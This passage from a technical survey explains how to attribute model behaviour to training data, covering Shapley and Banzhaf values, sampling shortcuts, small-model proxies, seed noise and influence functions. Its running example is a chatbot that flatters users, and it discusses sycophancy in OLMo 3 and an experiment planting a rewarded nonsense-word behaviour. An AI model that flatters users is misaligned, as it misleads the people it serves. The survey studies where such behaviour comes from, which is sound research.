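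where $n_i$ is the size of the owner's dataset, $\bar n$ is the average size of the others, and $c_i$ measures how far the owner's data differ from everyone else's in ways that affect the score. Unless $c_i$ is zero, this shrinks like $\log I / I$. An estimator whose error shrinks faster than that is eventually accurate in relative terms, and the paper shows that sampling random orders qualifies if the budget is large enough. One could also use the formula itself as a cheap approximation, but its error shrinks like $1/I$, so the relative error falls only like $1/\log I$, which is very slow. The theory doesn't cover a pipeline of stages, where more than the mixture of data matters.

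### Stopping an order early

Ghorbani and Zou's Data Shapley uses truncation to reduce the computation for each order in which data is added. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as adding data until the marginal contribution becomes negligible, then counting the remaining contributions in that order as zero. The justification is that an extra example matters less as the dataset grows.

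The assumption is reasonable for single examples in a large dataset but bad for components that amplify one another. Suppose the makers of the flattering model stop evaluating each order once a component adds nothing. In the order C, A, B, they stop after C, which adds nothing by itself, so A gets no credit for its 60 points. In the order A, B, C, they stop after B, so C gets no credit for its 30. Over all six orders, each component's average falls from 20 points to 10, and half of the flattery is not attributed to any component.

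A safer rule is to stop when the score comes close to the full pipeline's score, which the analyst already knows. For the flattering model, this rule gives the right answer in every order. It can still fail if later components would move the score away from the full pipeline's score and then back.

Sun and colleagues train a neural network to predict Shapley values for new test images, and they use two further shortcuts. They score each coalition after only the first few passes through its data, with a raised learning rate, assuming that early results can stand in for final ones. They also group the training examples. To value an example, they treat each member of its group as a separate player and every other group as a single player. With 10,000 examples in 100 equal groups, that leaves 199 players. There are still too many coalitions to score them all, so sampling remains necessary, and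 merging players changes the shares, as it did when A and B became "warm text". In their experiments on image datasets, these shortcuts made training the network up to two orders of magnitude faster.

### Reusing every model for every component

The Banzhaf value allows a more economical estimate, which Wang and Jia call Maximum Sample Reuse. The analyst draws random coalitions by including each component with probability one half, trains one model on each, and estimates the value of component $i$ as

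$$\hat\psi_i = \text{average score of coalitions with } i \;-\; \text{average score of coalitions without } i$$

When models are trained on random coalitions of components, every model contributes to the estimate for every component. A thousand random coalitions give each component about 500 runs with it and 500 without it. Adding a thousand components one at a time in a random order takes almost as many runs but yields only one marginal contribution for each.

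This works because the other components have the same distribution whether or not $i$ is present. Shapley weights give every coalition size the same total weight. If an analyst sampled coalitions that way, those containing $i$ would mostly be large and those without it mostly small, so the difference between their averages would mix the effect of $i$ with the effect of having more data. Wang and Jia show that, among the existing data values in this family, only the Banzhaf value has an efficient estimator of this kind.

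They also prove that the number of runs needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$ to keep the largest error among $n$ components below a fixed limit. To keep the combined error (the square root of the summed squared errors) below a fixed limit, the number of runs grows slightly faster than $n$. They derive a lower bound on the number of runs that any estimator needs, and their estimator comes close to it.

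However, the two averages come from different coalitions, so variation from the other components remains as noise. With 100 random coalitions, the standard error for A in the flattering model would be about 4 points even if training involved no randomness. A datamodel fitted to the same runs by regression can remove part of this noise by accounting for the other components' separate effects.

### The bill for datamodels

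Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. With heavily optimised code, each took 17 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a total of about 1,400 A100-hours. A machine with eight A100s can train 40,000 of these classifiers a day, so the full set would take about a week.

Using other subset fractions requires more computation, because each fraction needs its own models. The team trained 1.5 million classifiers on random 10% subsets of CIFAR-10, 750,000 on 20% subsets and 600,000 on 75% subsets. Including models for a second dataset of satellite images, the team trained about four million networks in total.

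The same 300,000 classifiers serve every target image, so each explanation takes little computation, even if the total seems large for photographs 32 pixels wide. The team fitted a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, which works out to five trained classifiers per datamodel. The regressions were also difficult to run, since each had 50,000 unknown coefficients and up to 300,000 rows. Most standard software was too slow or ran out of memory, so the researchers wrote their own.

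None of this carries over to large language models, mainly because a single training run takes too much computation. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that training a 760-million-parameter language model takes about $7 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. An A100 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 155 hours, compared with 17 seconds for the image classifier. 300,000 runs would take more than 46 million A100-hours, for a model far smaller than the ones people use.

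The number of unknowns also grows with the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues' pool of pretraining text had 80 million passages, compared with 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. A penalised regression can estimate more unknowns than there are runs if only a few of the coefficients matter. OLMo 3's sycophancy survived the removal of most of the model's preference data, so it doesn't seem to depend on only a few examples. Khaddaj and colleagues instead estimate the coefficients from gradients, which introduces the inaccuracy described earlier. For each model they use, this takes as much computation as about 38 trainings of the 760-million-parameter model.

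### Small models in place of large ones

Sampling and reuse reduce the number of runs. Other shortcuts reduce the compute needed for each coalition by relying on an assumption about what training on it would have produced. The most common is to train small models and assume that a change in the data affects large models in the same way.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether small models' results predict those of large ones by training language models of several sizes on ten bodies of text. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, books or Markdown files, and four came from methods for selecting data. They measured how well each model predicted text from six test sets. Across the ten training sets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model took 175 times less compute to train. (An appendix instead gives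 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute for the same comparison.) On two multiple-choice tests, small models that did no better than guessing still had losses that correlated highly with those of the large model.

The assumption failed first on question answering. The smallest models, trained with 1/370 of the compute, tracked the large one on four test sets but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask factual questions. Agreement on individual test items was high for most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, and lower for SQuAD.

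Ten training sets as different as Wikipedia and Markdown files are a fairly easy test, because they should change any model's losses a lot. Leaving one suspicious batch out of a mixed pipeline is a subtler change, and an experiment with image classifiers comes closer to it. For each of four test images, the researchers removed training images chosen by estimated influence, similarity or class, or at random, and averaged eight models per training set. Across these removals, the margins of a narrow network and a wide one were roughly linearly related.

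To transfer shares from a small model to a large one, an analyst needs the two models' scores to be linearly related. If the large model's score is $a + b$ times the small model's score, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every coalition, then every Shapley value is $b$ times as large, by the linearity axiom, and the proportions are unchanged. If the models only rank the coalitions in the same order, the shares can differ. Squaring the flattery rate, for example, preserved the ranking but raised C's share from a third to a half.

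Behaviours such as flattery pose a more basic difficulty. Khaddaj and colleagues measured losses, which even a tiny model has. But a 57-million-parameter model can barely hold a conversation, so it may show no flattery to measure, and a component that matters only in capable models would get a share of zero. The result can also depend on the small models' learning rate, as it did for Wang, Wu and colleagues.

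### Rebuilding a coalition from single-source models

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found a way to value nine sources of preference data with nine training runs. Training a model on every non-empty coalition would have taken 511. (The empty coalition is the model before preference training, which already exists.)

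Their method applies to preference optimisation that compares the model being trained with a fixed reference model. The loss depends only on how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply, relative to the reference, compared with the rejected one. Suppose that training goes through the sources one after another, and that the model produced by each source becomes the reference for the next. If every stage reaches the exact optimum of its loss, source $i$ always changes the relative log-probabilities of two replies by the same amount, whatever came before it. The changes add up, the order of the sources doesn't matter, and the log-probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ under coalition $S$ is

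$$\log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

plus a constant that is the same for all replies to that prompt. Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ is the model trained on source $i$ alone. The behaviour score can still contain interactions, because the log-probabilities add up but a score such as the quality of the most probable reply does not.

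The assumption requires the data to determine the relative score of every pair of possible replies, whereas a real dataset usually has one pair per prompt. It also implies that a source has its full effect even if an identical source came before it, so adding an exact copy of a dataset doubles the effect. With pooled training, the copy would leave the optimum unchanged. The method therefore values sources for sequential training, but most developers mix their preference data.

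Tamine and colleagues checked the formula on four small language models. They trained the models on coalitions of three, six and nine sources, each in three different orders. On 512 held-out examples, they compared the measured gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected replies with the gap reconstructed by the formula. They also repeated runs of the same sequence with new seeds and measured the average difference between them. Every reconstruction error was less than twice that average.

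That is encouraging, but twice the seed noise still matters when a marginal contribution is the difference between two such scores. The check also covers only three of the 511 coalitions per model, and it tests gaps in log-probability, not the Shapley values computed from them. In a comparison using the smallest model, sequential and pooled training produced different rankings of the two replies on 1.3% of the held-out pairs with three sources and on 3.0% with nine, so the two procedures differ more as coalitions grow.

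Another limitation is that the formula can only score complete replies that already exist, not generate new ones. To compute Shapley values, the researchers sampled 16 replies per prompt from the starting model and selected the highest-scoring reply for each reconstructed coalition. If the starting model never flatters, none of the 16 replies will contain flattery, and every coalition will score zero for it.

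### Valuing contributors to an image generator

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining altogether. The method is for image generators whose prompts identify the contributors, as when each training picture has a caption naming the artist. It assumes that the full model, given a prompt naming an artist, produces much the same images as a model trained only on a coalition that includes that artist. To score a coalition, the analyst generates images from the full model using only the coalition's prompts. The analyst then fits an ensemble of decision trees to several hundred such scores and computes the ensemble's Shapley values exactly.

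They compared these scores with real training runs on 100 coalitions for each of three datasets. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the range of scores, next to the error between two real training runs with different seeds.

| Dataset | Error of the shortcut | Error between seeds | Minutes per coalition, shortcut | Minutes per coalition, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 (20 classes of photograph) | 0.071 | 0.053 | 11 | 234 |
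| ArtBench (258 painters) | 0.124 | 0.082 | 11 | 129 |
| Fashion-Product (100 brands) | 0.265 | 0.116 | 35 | 105 |

The shortcut does well on CIFAR-20, where 600 coalitions take about 107 hours instead of 2,300. It does worst on the fashion brands, with more than twice the seed error, and is only three times faster there. This may be because much of what the model learns about shoes and shirts is common to many brands, so a model trained on only a few brands would draw them differently from the full model.

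Lu and colleagues also tested the method on an image generator trained on skin photographs from ten hospitals. Its images showed an unwanted correlation of 0.21 between apparent sex and apparent melanoma. The method attributed the correlation mainly to one hospital, and when they retrained without that hospital's photographs, the correlation dropped almost to zero. Retraining gives good evidence of that hospital's effect even if the shares assigned to the other nine are wrong.

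The assumption rules out some of the effects that make attribution difficult. A model may paint a convincing Van Gogh partly because it was trained on other Post-Impressionists, but the shortcut evaluates Van Gogh's coalition using images that already benefit from that training. The calculation also leaves out a component like C, which amplifies what others contribute and has no prompts of its own. The same problem arises when a chatbot gushes about people's essays, because their prompts don't mention the web documents it learned this from.

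### A handful of components or millions of documents

The exact calculation is often feasible for a few large components. A team that suspects five parts of its fine-tuning and preference data has 32 coalitions, or 160 runs with five seeds each, all starting from the same pretrained model. Ten components require 5,120 runs, which is realistic only for small models or very short training stages. A few hundred random coalitions with Maximum Sample Reuse are a better choice at that size if the team is content with Banzhaf values. If the components are parts of pretraining, the team can train small models on every coalition and use large runs to check the one or two coalitions that matter most to its decision.

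With millions of documents, developers can feasibly group them into a few dozen sources and sample coalitions of those sources. They can also rank individual documents by gradient, retrain without the top-ranked group, and compare the result with removing an equal number of random documents. This takes three runs per seed, including one of the full pipeline. Computing Shapley values for single documents by retraining is infeasible. Sixty points divided among 100 million documents is less than a millionth of a point each, and if the score varies by one point between seeds, measuring a single effect of that size would take trillions of runs.

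## Instability across random seeds

Training on the same components with different seeds produces different models and usually different behaviour scores. The value function $v(S)$ is an average over seeds, but developers can train with only a few, so each estimate of $v(S)$ contains some error. If a coalition's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, their average over $r$ seeds has standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$.

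Leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and Banzhaf values are all weighted sums of these entries, so the errors carry through to the shares. If a method multiplies the entry for coalition $S$ by $c_S$, and the errors are independent, the variance of the result is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_S \frac{c_S^2}{r_S}$$

where $r_S$ is the number of seeds for that coalition.

### Noise in the flattering model

Suppose each training run of the flattering model gives a score that differs from $v(S)$ by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. (A percentage can't fall below zero, so the real noise in the rows that score 0 would be smaller.) With one run per entry, a leave-one-out effect has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2} \approx 14.1$ points, because it subtracts one entry from another. A Shapley value uses all eight entries, four with a weight of 1/3 and four with a weight of 1/6,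 so its standard deviation is about 7.5 points. A Banzhaf value gives all eight a weight of 1/4, so its standard deviation is about 7.1 points.

| Method | Training runs | True value for A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, one run per entry | 4 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Leave-one-out, two runs per entry | 8 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Shapley | 8 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Banzhaf | 8 | 22.5 | 7.1 |

Leave-one-out is at a disadvantage partly because it uses half as many runs. If the makers care only about A, they can split all eight runs evenly between the full pipeline and the pipeline without A. The standard deviation is then 7.1, the same as for the Banzhaf value. But with the Banzhaf value, the same eight runs give this precision for A, B and C at once.

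The errors in the shares are also correlated. All three leave-one-out effects are differences from the same full-pipeline score, so if that run scores 10 points too high, all three effects rise by 10, and A and B appear to matter when they don't. This shared error doesn't change the ranking, because it cancels when we compare two components. C's effect exceeds A's by 30 points and the difference has a standard deviation of 14.1, so noise puts A above C only about one time in 60.

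The Shapley values are all 20, so any difference between the estimated shares is noise. With one run per entry, the gap between the largest and smallest share would average about 12 points. The makers might see shares of 26, 20 and 14 and conclude that one component is nearly twice as important as another. Five seeds per entry, or 40 runs, would reduce the average gap to about 5 points.

The Banzhaf value doesn't help here, because it always ranks three components the same way the Shapley value does. Under both methods, A's value minus C's is half of $v(\{A\}) - v(\{C\})$ plus half of $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B,C\})$. The two rankings can differ only with four or more components.

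### Rankings of single images

Wang and Jia measured how much seed noise affects the values of individual training examples. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, mislabelled 10% of them, and used a small neural network's accuracy as the score. They sampled 50,000 subsets each for the Shapley and Banzhaf values, and allowed the same number of samples for leave-one-out. They trained five models with different seeds on every subset, which gave five versions of each value, and compared the rankings of 20 images, five of them mislabelled.

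| Method | Average rank correlation between seeds |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | 0.856 |

Each method's rankings, leave-one-out and Shapley, were almost unrelated from one seed to the next. The values varied between seeds by much more than their own size, and the estimates for mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those for clean ones. Across the whole dataset, fewer than 10% of the images that either method placed in the top or bottom group stayed there on all five seeds, even when the group was half of the data.

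Some of the striking contrast with the Banzhaf value may come from the estimators, as Wang and Jia acknowledge. The Banzhaf estimate for each image uses every model, while the Shapley estimate for each image uses only about 25 marginal contributions from 50,000 subsets.

All five versions also used the same random subsets. An image may get a high Banzhaf estimate because the subsets that contain it happen to be good for other reasons, and this error repeats on every seed. The 0.856 figure therefore probably overstates how closely a second analyst who drew new subsets would reproduce the ranking.

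A stable ranking can also be inaccurate. In a separate test with neural networks on 13 datasets, Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels and checked how many of the mislabelled examples were among the 10% with the lowest values. Banzhaf values did best on six datasets and other methods on the other seven. On a CIFAR-10 task of telling dogs from cats, the lowest-valued 10% contained about 22% of the mislabelled images with Banzhaf values, 15% with Shapley values and 9% with leave-one-out, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

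### Why equal weights resist noise

Wang and Jia explain the stability of the Banzhaf value through what they call the safety margin. They consider pairs of components $i$ and $j$ where, at every coalition size, adding $i$ raises the score on average by at least $\tau$ more than adding $j$ does. The safety margin is the size of the smallest disturbance to the value function that can reverse the ranking of at least one such pair. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all $2^n$ coalitions.

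A disturbance does most harm where a method places most weight. Leave-one-out depends on very few coalitions, so errors in just two of them can reverse a pair. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, which leaves no especially vulnerable entry, and Wang and Jia prove that it has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. The margins are

$$\text{LOO: } \tau, \qquad \text{Shapley: } \frac{\tau\,(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2} 1/\binom{n-2}{k}}}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf: } \tau\, 2^{n/2-1}$$

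The Banzhaf margin looks enormous for large $n$, but the total error also grows with the number of coalitions. If the typical error per coalition is $\sigma$, the total is $\sigma\,2^{n/2}$. Dividing each margin by $2^{n/2}$ gives the typical error per coalition that each method is certain to withstand, as a multiple of $\tau$:

| Components | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
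| 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.50 |

These are worst cases, in which an adversary chooses the errors. Errors from random seeds are much less likely to reverse a ranking. Suppose there are ten components, $\tau$ is 10 points, and the makers train all 1,024 coalitions once with independent noise of 5 points. The guarantee for the Shapley value covers errors of only 1.8 points. Yet the difference between two Shapley values has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so noise would almost never reverse the order of a pair at least 10 points apart. The standard deviation is 0.4 points for the Banzhaf value and 7.1 for leave-one-out. Wang and Jia name the worst-case assumption as a limitation and leave a theory based on the actual noise of training to future work.

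The guarantee doesn't apply to the flattering model. A adds 30 points more than C to the empty coalition but 30 points less when B is present, so neither adds more at every coalition size. Components that amplify or replace one another will often fail this condition.

Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, showed that the Banzhaf value is not always the most stable. They varied the probability $w$ that each of the other components is present, which is 0.5 for the Banzhaf value and 1 for leave-one-out. The value of $w$ that gave the most consistent rankings across ten seeds differed between datasets.

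Their explanation is that noise may depend on the size of the coalition. In their model, adding a component multiplies the noise variance by a fixed factor, $\sigma_{22}/\sigma_{11}$, and $\sigma_{12}$ controls how far errors in different coalitions move together. Provided that $\sigma_{12}$ is smaller than both variances, the most robust weighting is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{11} - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11} + \sigma_{22} - 2\sigma_{12}}$$

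When the two variances are equal, this gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. If small coalitions are noisier, it gives more weight to large ones. Li and Yu describe the model as idealised, but an analyst can check its main idea by repeating a few small and large coalitions with several seeds.

Choosing $w$ for stability also changes what the value measures. Suppose errors in different coalitions are unrelated and each added component halves the noise variance. Then $w^*$ is 2/3, and the flattering model's values are 16.7 for A and 26.7 for C. If each component doubles the variance instead, $w^*$ is 1/3 and the two values swap. The makers would reverse their ranking of A and C because different coalitions are noisier, even though $v$ is unchanged. If they have a definite question, such as what happens when they delete A from the full pipeline, they should use the weighting that matches it and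 reduce the noise by running more seeds.

### Small and large components

Single images are the worst case because removing one changes the score so little. To measure an effect of size $\delta$ that is two standard errors from zero, the makers need about $8\sigma^2/\delta^2$ seeds for each of the two pipelines compared. If the noise $\sigma$ is 10 points, one seed each is enough for an effect of 30 points. An effect of 10 points needs 8 seeds, one of 1 point needs 800, and one of a hundredth of a point needs 8 million.

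*Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that reports of attribution methods failing to predict leave-one-out results rest on comparisons that are mostly noise. A method could exactly predict the average effect of removing an example and still show almost no correlation with individual retrainings. Larger components give a stronger signal if removing them has an effect. A's leave-one-out effect is zero however many documents it contains, so more seeds would only confirm that.

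Grouping small components may also help, because two runs can learn the same thing from different examples. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues tested this in *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), using a model trained on 5,000 artificial tasks to make predictions from tables. The generator that produced the tasks recorded which mechanisms it used in each, such as missing data or a misleading shortcut. The rank correlation between runs was 0.82 for influence estimates of single tasks and 0.86 for estimates grouped by mechanism. The gain is small, and it gives little information about the noise in retraining because the estimates came from trained models.

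Their retraining experiment shows that removing a group can have an effect larger than the noise. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest estimated influence lowered the model's average score on real datasets by 0.013, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs. The drop from the targeted removal is therefore nearly three standard deviations larger than the average drop from random removal.

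Shares can also change because the rest of the data changes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, asked how often an example's value has the wrong sign when someone draws all the other examples afresh from the same source. Let $\mu_k$ be the example's average marginal contribution to coalitions of size $k$, and $s_k^2$ the variance of that contribution across redrawn datasets. With $n$ examples, the probabilities of a wrong sign satisfy

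$$P_{\text{LOO}} \le \frac{s_{n-1}^2}{\mu_{n-1}^2}, \qquad P_{\text{Shapley}} \le \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k s_k^2}{\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \mu_k\big)^2}$$

Contributions normally shrink as the coalition grows, while their variance rises. Leave-one-out uses only the largest coalition, so it combines the smallest signal with a large variance, and the upper bound on its error is at least as high as the Shapley value's. In experiments with BERT on standard text datasets, Shapley values kept their signs more consistently than leave-one-out scores, although a higher upper bound alone doesn't prove that the actual error is higher.

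The result covers only examples whose average effect has the same sign, helpful or harmful, at every coalition size. The effect of OLMo 3's judged block seemed to change sign when the other block was present, so a component like it has no single correct sign for a method to find.

### How noise lowers the LDS

Seed noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. The LDS compares a method's predictions with the outputs of retrained models, and if those outputs are noisy, even perfect predictions won't match them. Vary and colleagues measured the problem by retraining models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half.

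The noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ is the variance in a model's output between seeds on the same training subset, divided by the variance in the average output between subsets. The median was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. So on CIFAR-10, changing the seed altered the output more than changing half of the training data did.

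With $R$ seeds per subset, noise shrinks an ordinary correlation by the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The rank correlation that the LDS uses shrinks by nearly the same amount. The factor is also the highest score that a perfect method could expect:

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
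| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, a method that scores 0.4 might be nearly perfect if the test used one seed, or mediocre if it used twenty. Scores from papers with different numbers of seeds therefore can't be compared without a correction. Adding more subsets doesn't help, because the noise shrinks the correlation by the same factor however many subsets there are.

The ratios for the two language models may be low because both started from a pretrained model, while the image classifier started from random weights. If so, developers who study fine-tuning data would probably see less variation between seeds, although reinforcement learning can vary a great deal between seeds even from a fixed starting point.

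Vary and colleagues' correction needs only two seeds per subset. The analyst estimates the noise from the difference between the two outputs on the same subset, then subtracts the noise's contribution from the variance of the averaged outputs before computing the correlation. For example, a measured correlation of 0.30 with two seeds and a ratio of 3.43 becomes $0.30 \times \sqrt{1 + 3.43/2} \approx 0.49$. Charles Spearman proposed this kind of correction in 1904 for psychological measurements.

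The correction also changes how best to divide a fixed number of runs between seeds and subsets. With averaging alone, more seeds reduce the shrinkage but leave fewer subsets, and the error falls roughly with the cube root of the number of runs. With the correction, two seeds are enough and the error falls with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of eight. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds. To reproduce the usual five-seed score, including its shrinkage, the method needed two to five times fewer runs.

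Using few subsets causes a separate bias, because the sample rank correlation differs systematically from the true one. Vary and colleagues removed this bias with a classical formula, and 32 CIFAR-10 subsets then gave the same accuracy as 96 without it. They also published the outputs of their retrained models, so others can test a new attribution method on these datasets without repeating the retraining.

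The attribution scores are still noisy, because most methods compute them from trained models and different models produce different scores. Analysts usually average the scores over several models. Averaging affects the LDS according to the same formula, with the number of models in place of $R$. In most cases Vary and colleagues could predict the LDS of a large group of models to within 0.008 from two of them.

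### A planted behaviour on three seeds

Nautiyal's experiment with the nonsense word "frobnitz" shows how misleading a single seed can be. It is a small study by one independent researcher, but the cause of the behaviour is known, because he rewarded selected replies for containing "QZXBT". Three runs with identical settings but different seeds produced the behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. There were only 20 test prompts, but random variation in the test would rarely turn 20 successes into 8.

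The standard deviation of those three rates is 30 points, so a leave-one-out effect from one pair of runs would have a standard deviation of about 42 points. That is larger than the effect of any component in the flattering model's full pipeline.

Retraining without the rewarded replies lowered the rate on every seed, but with only three seeds, the size of the drop is uncertain. The average drop is about 27 points, with a standard 95% interval from about 1 to 53. These runs also came from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus applied throughout training instead of only in the first 200 steps. Nautiyal notes that they predate his checks that each run started fresh and finished.

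He then tested whether gradient-based methods could find the rewarded replies without retraining. On all three seeds, they found more than four times as many as random selection would. As a control, he ranked training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour. The table gives the proportion of selected replies that had earned the bonus.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
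|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that targets the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control did slightly better on two seeds. This form of reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same prompt, and a group whose replies all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps that contained it tended to have larger gradients. The methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning anything. Within those steps, no method picked out the right replies noticeably better than random selection.

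A finer test, which compared replies within a group and controlled for their fluency, gave different results on each seed. The direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. An analyst would therefore credit the size on seed 0 and the direction on seed 1. When Nautiyal generated new replies from the seed 1 model and repeated the test, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is consistent with chance. Randomness in generating replies therefore adds to the noise from training, and repeating the training is not enough to measure both.

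On every seed, however, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens pointed in a similar direction to a target built from the model's own replies containing the word. The signal seems to exist in the gradients of individual tokens and to disappear in the gradient of a whole reply, though a single nonsense word is an unusually easy case.

### Averaging over seeds

Developers can reduce seed noise by training on each coalition several times and averaging the results, which is how we defined $v$. Wang and Jia point out that this multiplies an already large amount of computation. Developers can also use the same seed with and without a component so that some of the noise cancels, but the result is then specific to that seed.

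If the analyst can train every coalition, extra runs can only go into more seeds. If the analyst is sampling coalitions, it is usually better to train new ones than to repeat old ones, because new coalitions average out both the seed noise and the variation from the other components. For the Banzhaf value of A, with seed noise of 10 points and 100 runs, 100 random coalitions with one seed each give a standard error of about 4.6 points, while 20 coalitions with five seeds each give about 9.4. A few repeats are still worthwhile, because without them the analyst can't tell how much of the error comes from the seed.

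### Attributing the whole distribution

A source's main effect may be to make the outcome more predictable across seeds, which an average can hide. Suppose that A and B each teach the model to flatter on 90% of seeds, independently, and that with C present the model flatters in 60% of its replies if it has learned the habit and in none otherwise. With both A and B, the model learns the habit on 99% of seeds. Removing A reduces that to 90%. The average score falls only from 59.4 to 54, but the standard deviation between seeds triples, from about 6 points to 18.

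*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes attributing this whole distribution of outcomes to the data. Its authors define a training example's influence as the difference between two distributions over seeds, one with the example and one without it. An analyst can measure that difference in several ways:

- The change in the mean is what the usual methods estimate, and what the LDS tests.
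- The change in the variance shows whether the example makes training more or less repeatable.
- The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outcomes of one distribution would have to move to match the other, so it responds to changes in both position and shape.

In a small experiment on fitting a curve to points, these measures picked out different examples. Removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but sharply increased the spread between seeds, and that point ranked first by Wasserstein distance. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the researchers identified images whose removal would make a prediction less variable without changing its mean much, and retraining confirmed this.

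To avoid retraining for every example, the method trains several models on the full data, estimates how each would change without a given example, and compares the two sets of outputs. This assumes that a small adjustment to each model approximates retraining it well, which is more plausible for removing one example than for removing a whole training stage.

When there are only a few large components, developers can retrain with different seeds, set $v(S)$ to the variance between seeds, and calculate leave-one-out effects or Shapley values from it. They would need many more seeds than for a mean, because a spread is harder to estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, five seeds give the standard deviation only to within about 35%, and getting within 10% takes about 50. A company that will train and release just one model may still find this worthwhile, since that model will be a single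 draw from the distribution rather than the average.

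## Attribution for a single trained model

An auditor usually has one deployed model to explain, and the average over seeds may not describe it. Suppose again that, without B, A teaches the model to flatter on 90% of seeds, so that it scores 60 on those seeds and 0 on the rest. A's average effect is 54 points, but retraining the deployed model with the same seed and without A would lower its score by 60 if it had learned to flatter, and by nothing if it hadn't.

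A developer choosing the next training set needs the average, because the next run will have a new seed and nobody can predict whether it will be one of the 90%.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish the two questions by splitting a prediction's squared error into two parts. If $\hat f$ is the predicted score and $f$ is the score of a model retrained with a random seed, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

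A better attribution method can reduce the first part, but not the second, which is seed noise. Fixing the seed removes this noise, so a method could in principle predict that run's score perfectly. Averaging such predictions over many seeds would give the average effect, but nobody could recover the 60 and the zero from an average of 54.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example from the slope of the model's output as that example's weight in the training loss changes. In this section, "data weight" means the weight of an example, and "parameters" means the numbers inside the model. If $m$ is the output of interest, removing example $k$ from $n$ training examples changes it by approximately

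$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(\theta)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\theta$ is the list of trained parameters.
- $\nabla \ell_k$ is the gradient of the loss on example $k$, which points in the direction that makes the model worse at that example.
- $H$ is the curvature of the average training loss, a table of its second derivatives.
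- $\nabla m$ is the rate at which the output changes with each parameter.

Removing example $k$ shifts the parameters in the direction of $\nabla \ell_k$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the shift largest in the directions where the loss curves least, because the other examples constrain the parameters least there. Multiplying by $\nabla m$ converts the shift into a change in the output.

The simplest case is a model with one parameter that predicts the average of ten ratings, with half the squared error as its loss, so the curvature is 1. If the average is 5 and one of the ratings is 14, the formula predicts that removing that rating lowers the average by 9/10, to 4.1. The other nine actually average 4. The formula is slightly wrong because it extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change in that rating's weight to the effect of removing it. With 1,000 ratings, the estimated change would be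 only 0.1% too small.

The usual derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. Neither assumption holds for a typical neural network, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* calls them unrealistic for deep learning. Researchers have still applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters. In large models, analysts also have to approximate $H$, which adds more error.

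### Following a change through the updates

Unrolled differentiation needs no assumption about where training ends, because it follows the effect of a small change in data weight through every update of the run. Let $s_t$ be the predicted difference in the parameters after $t$ updates if example $k$ is missing. It starts at zero and then follows the rule

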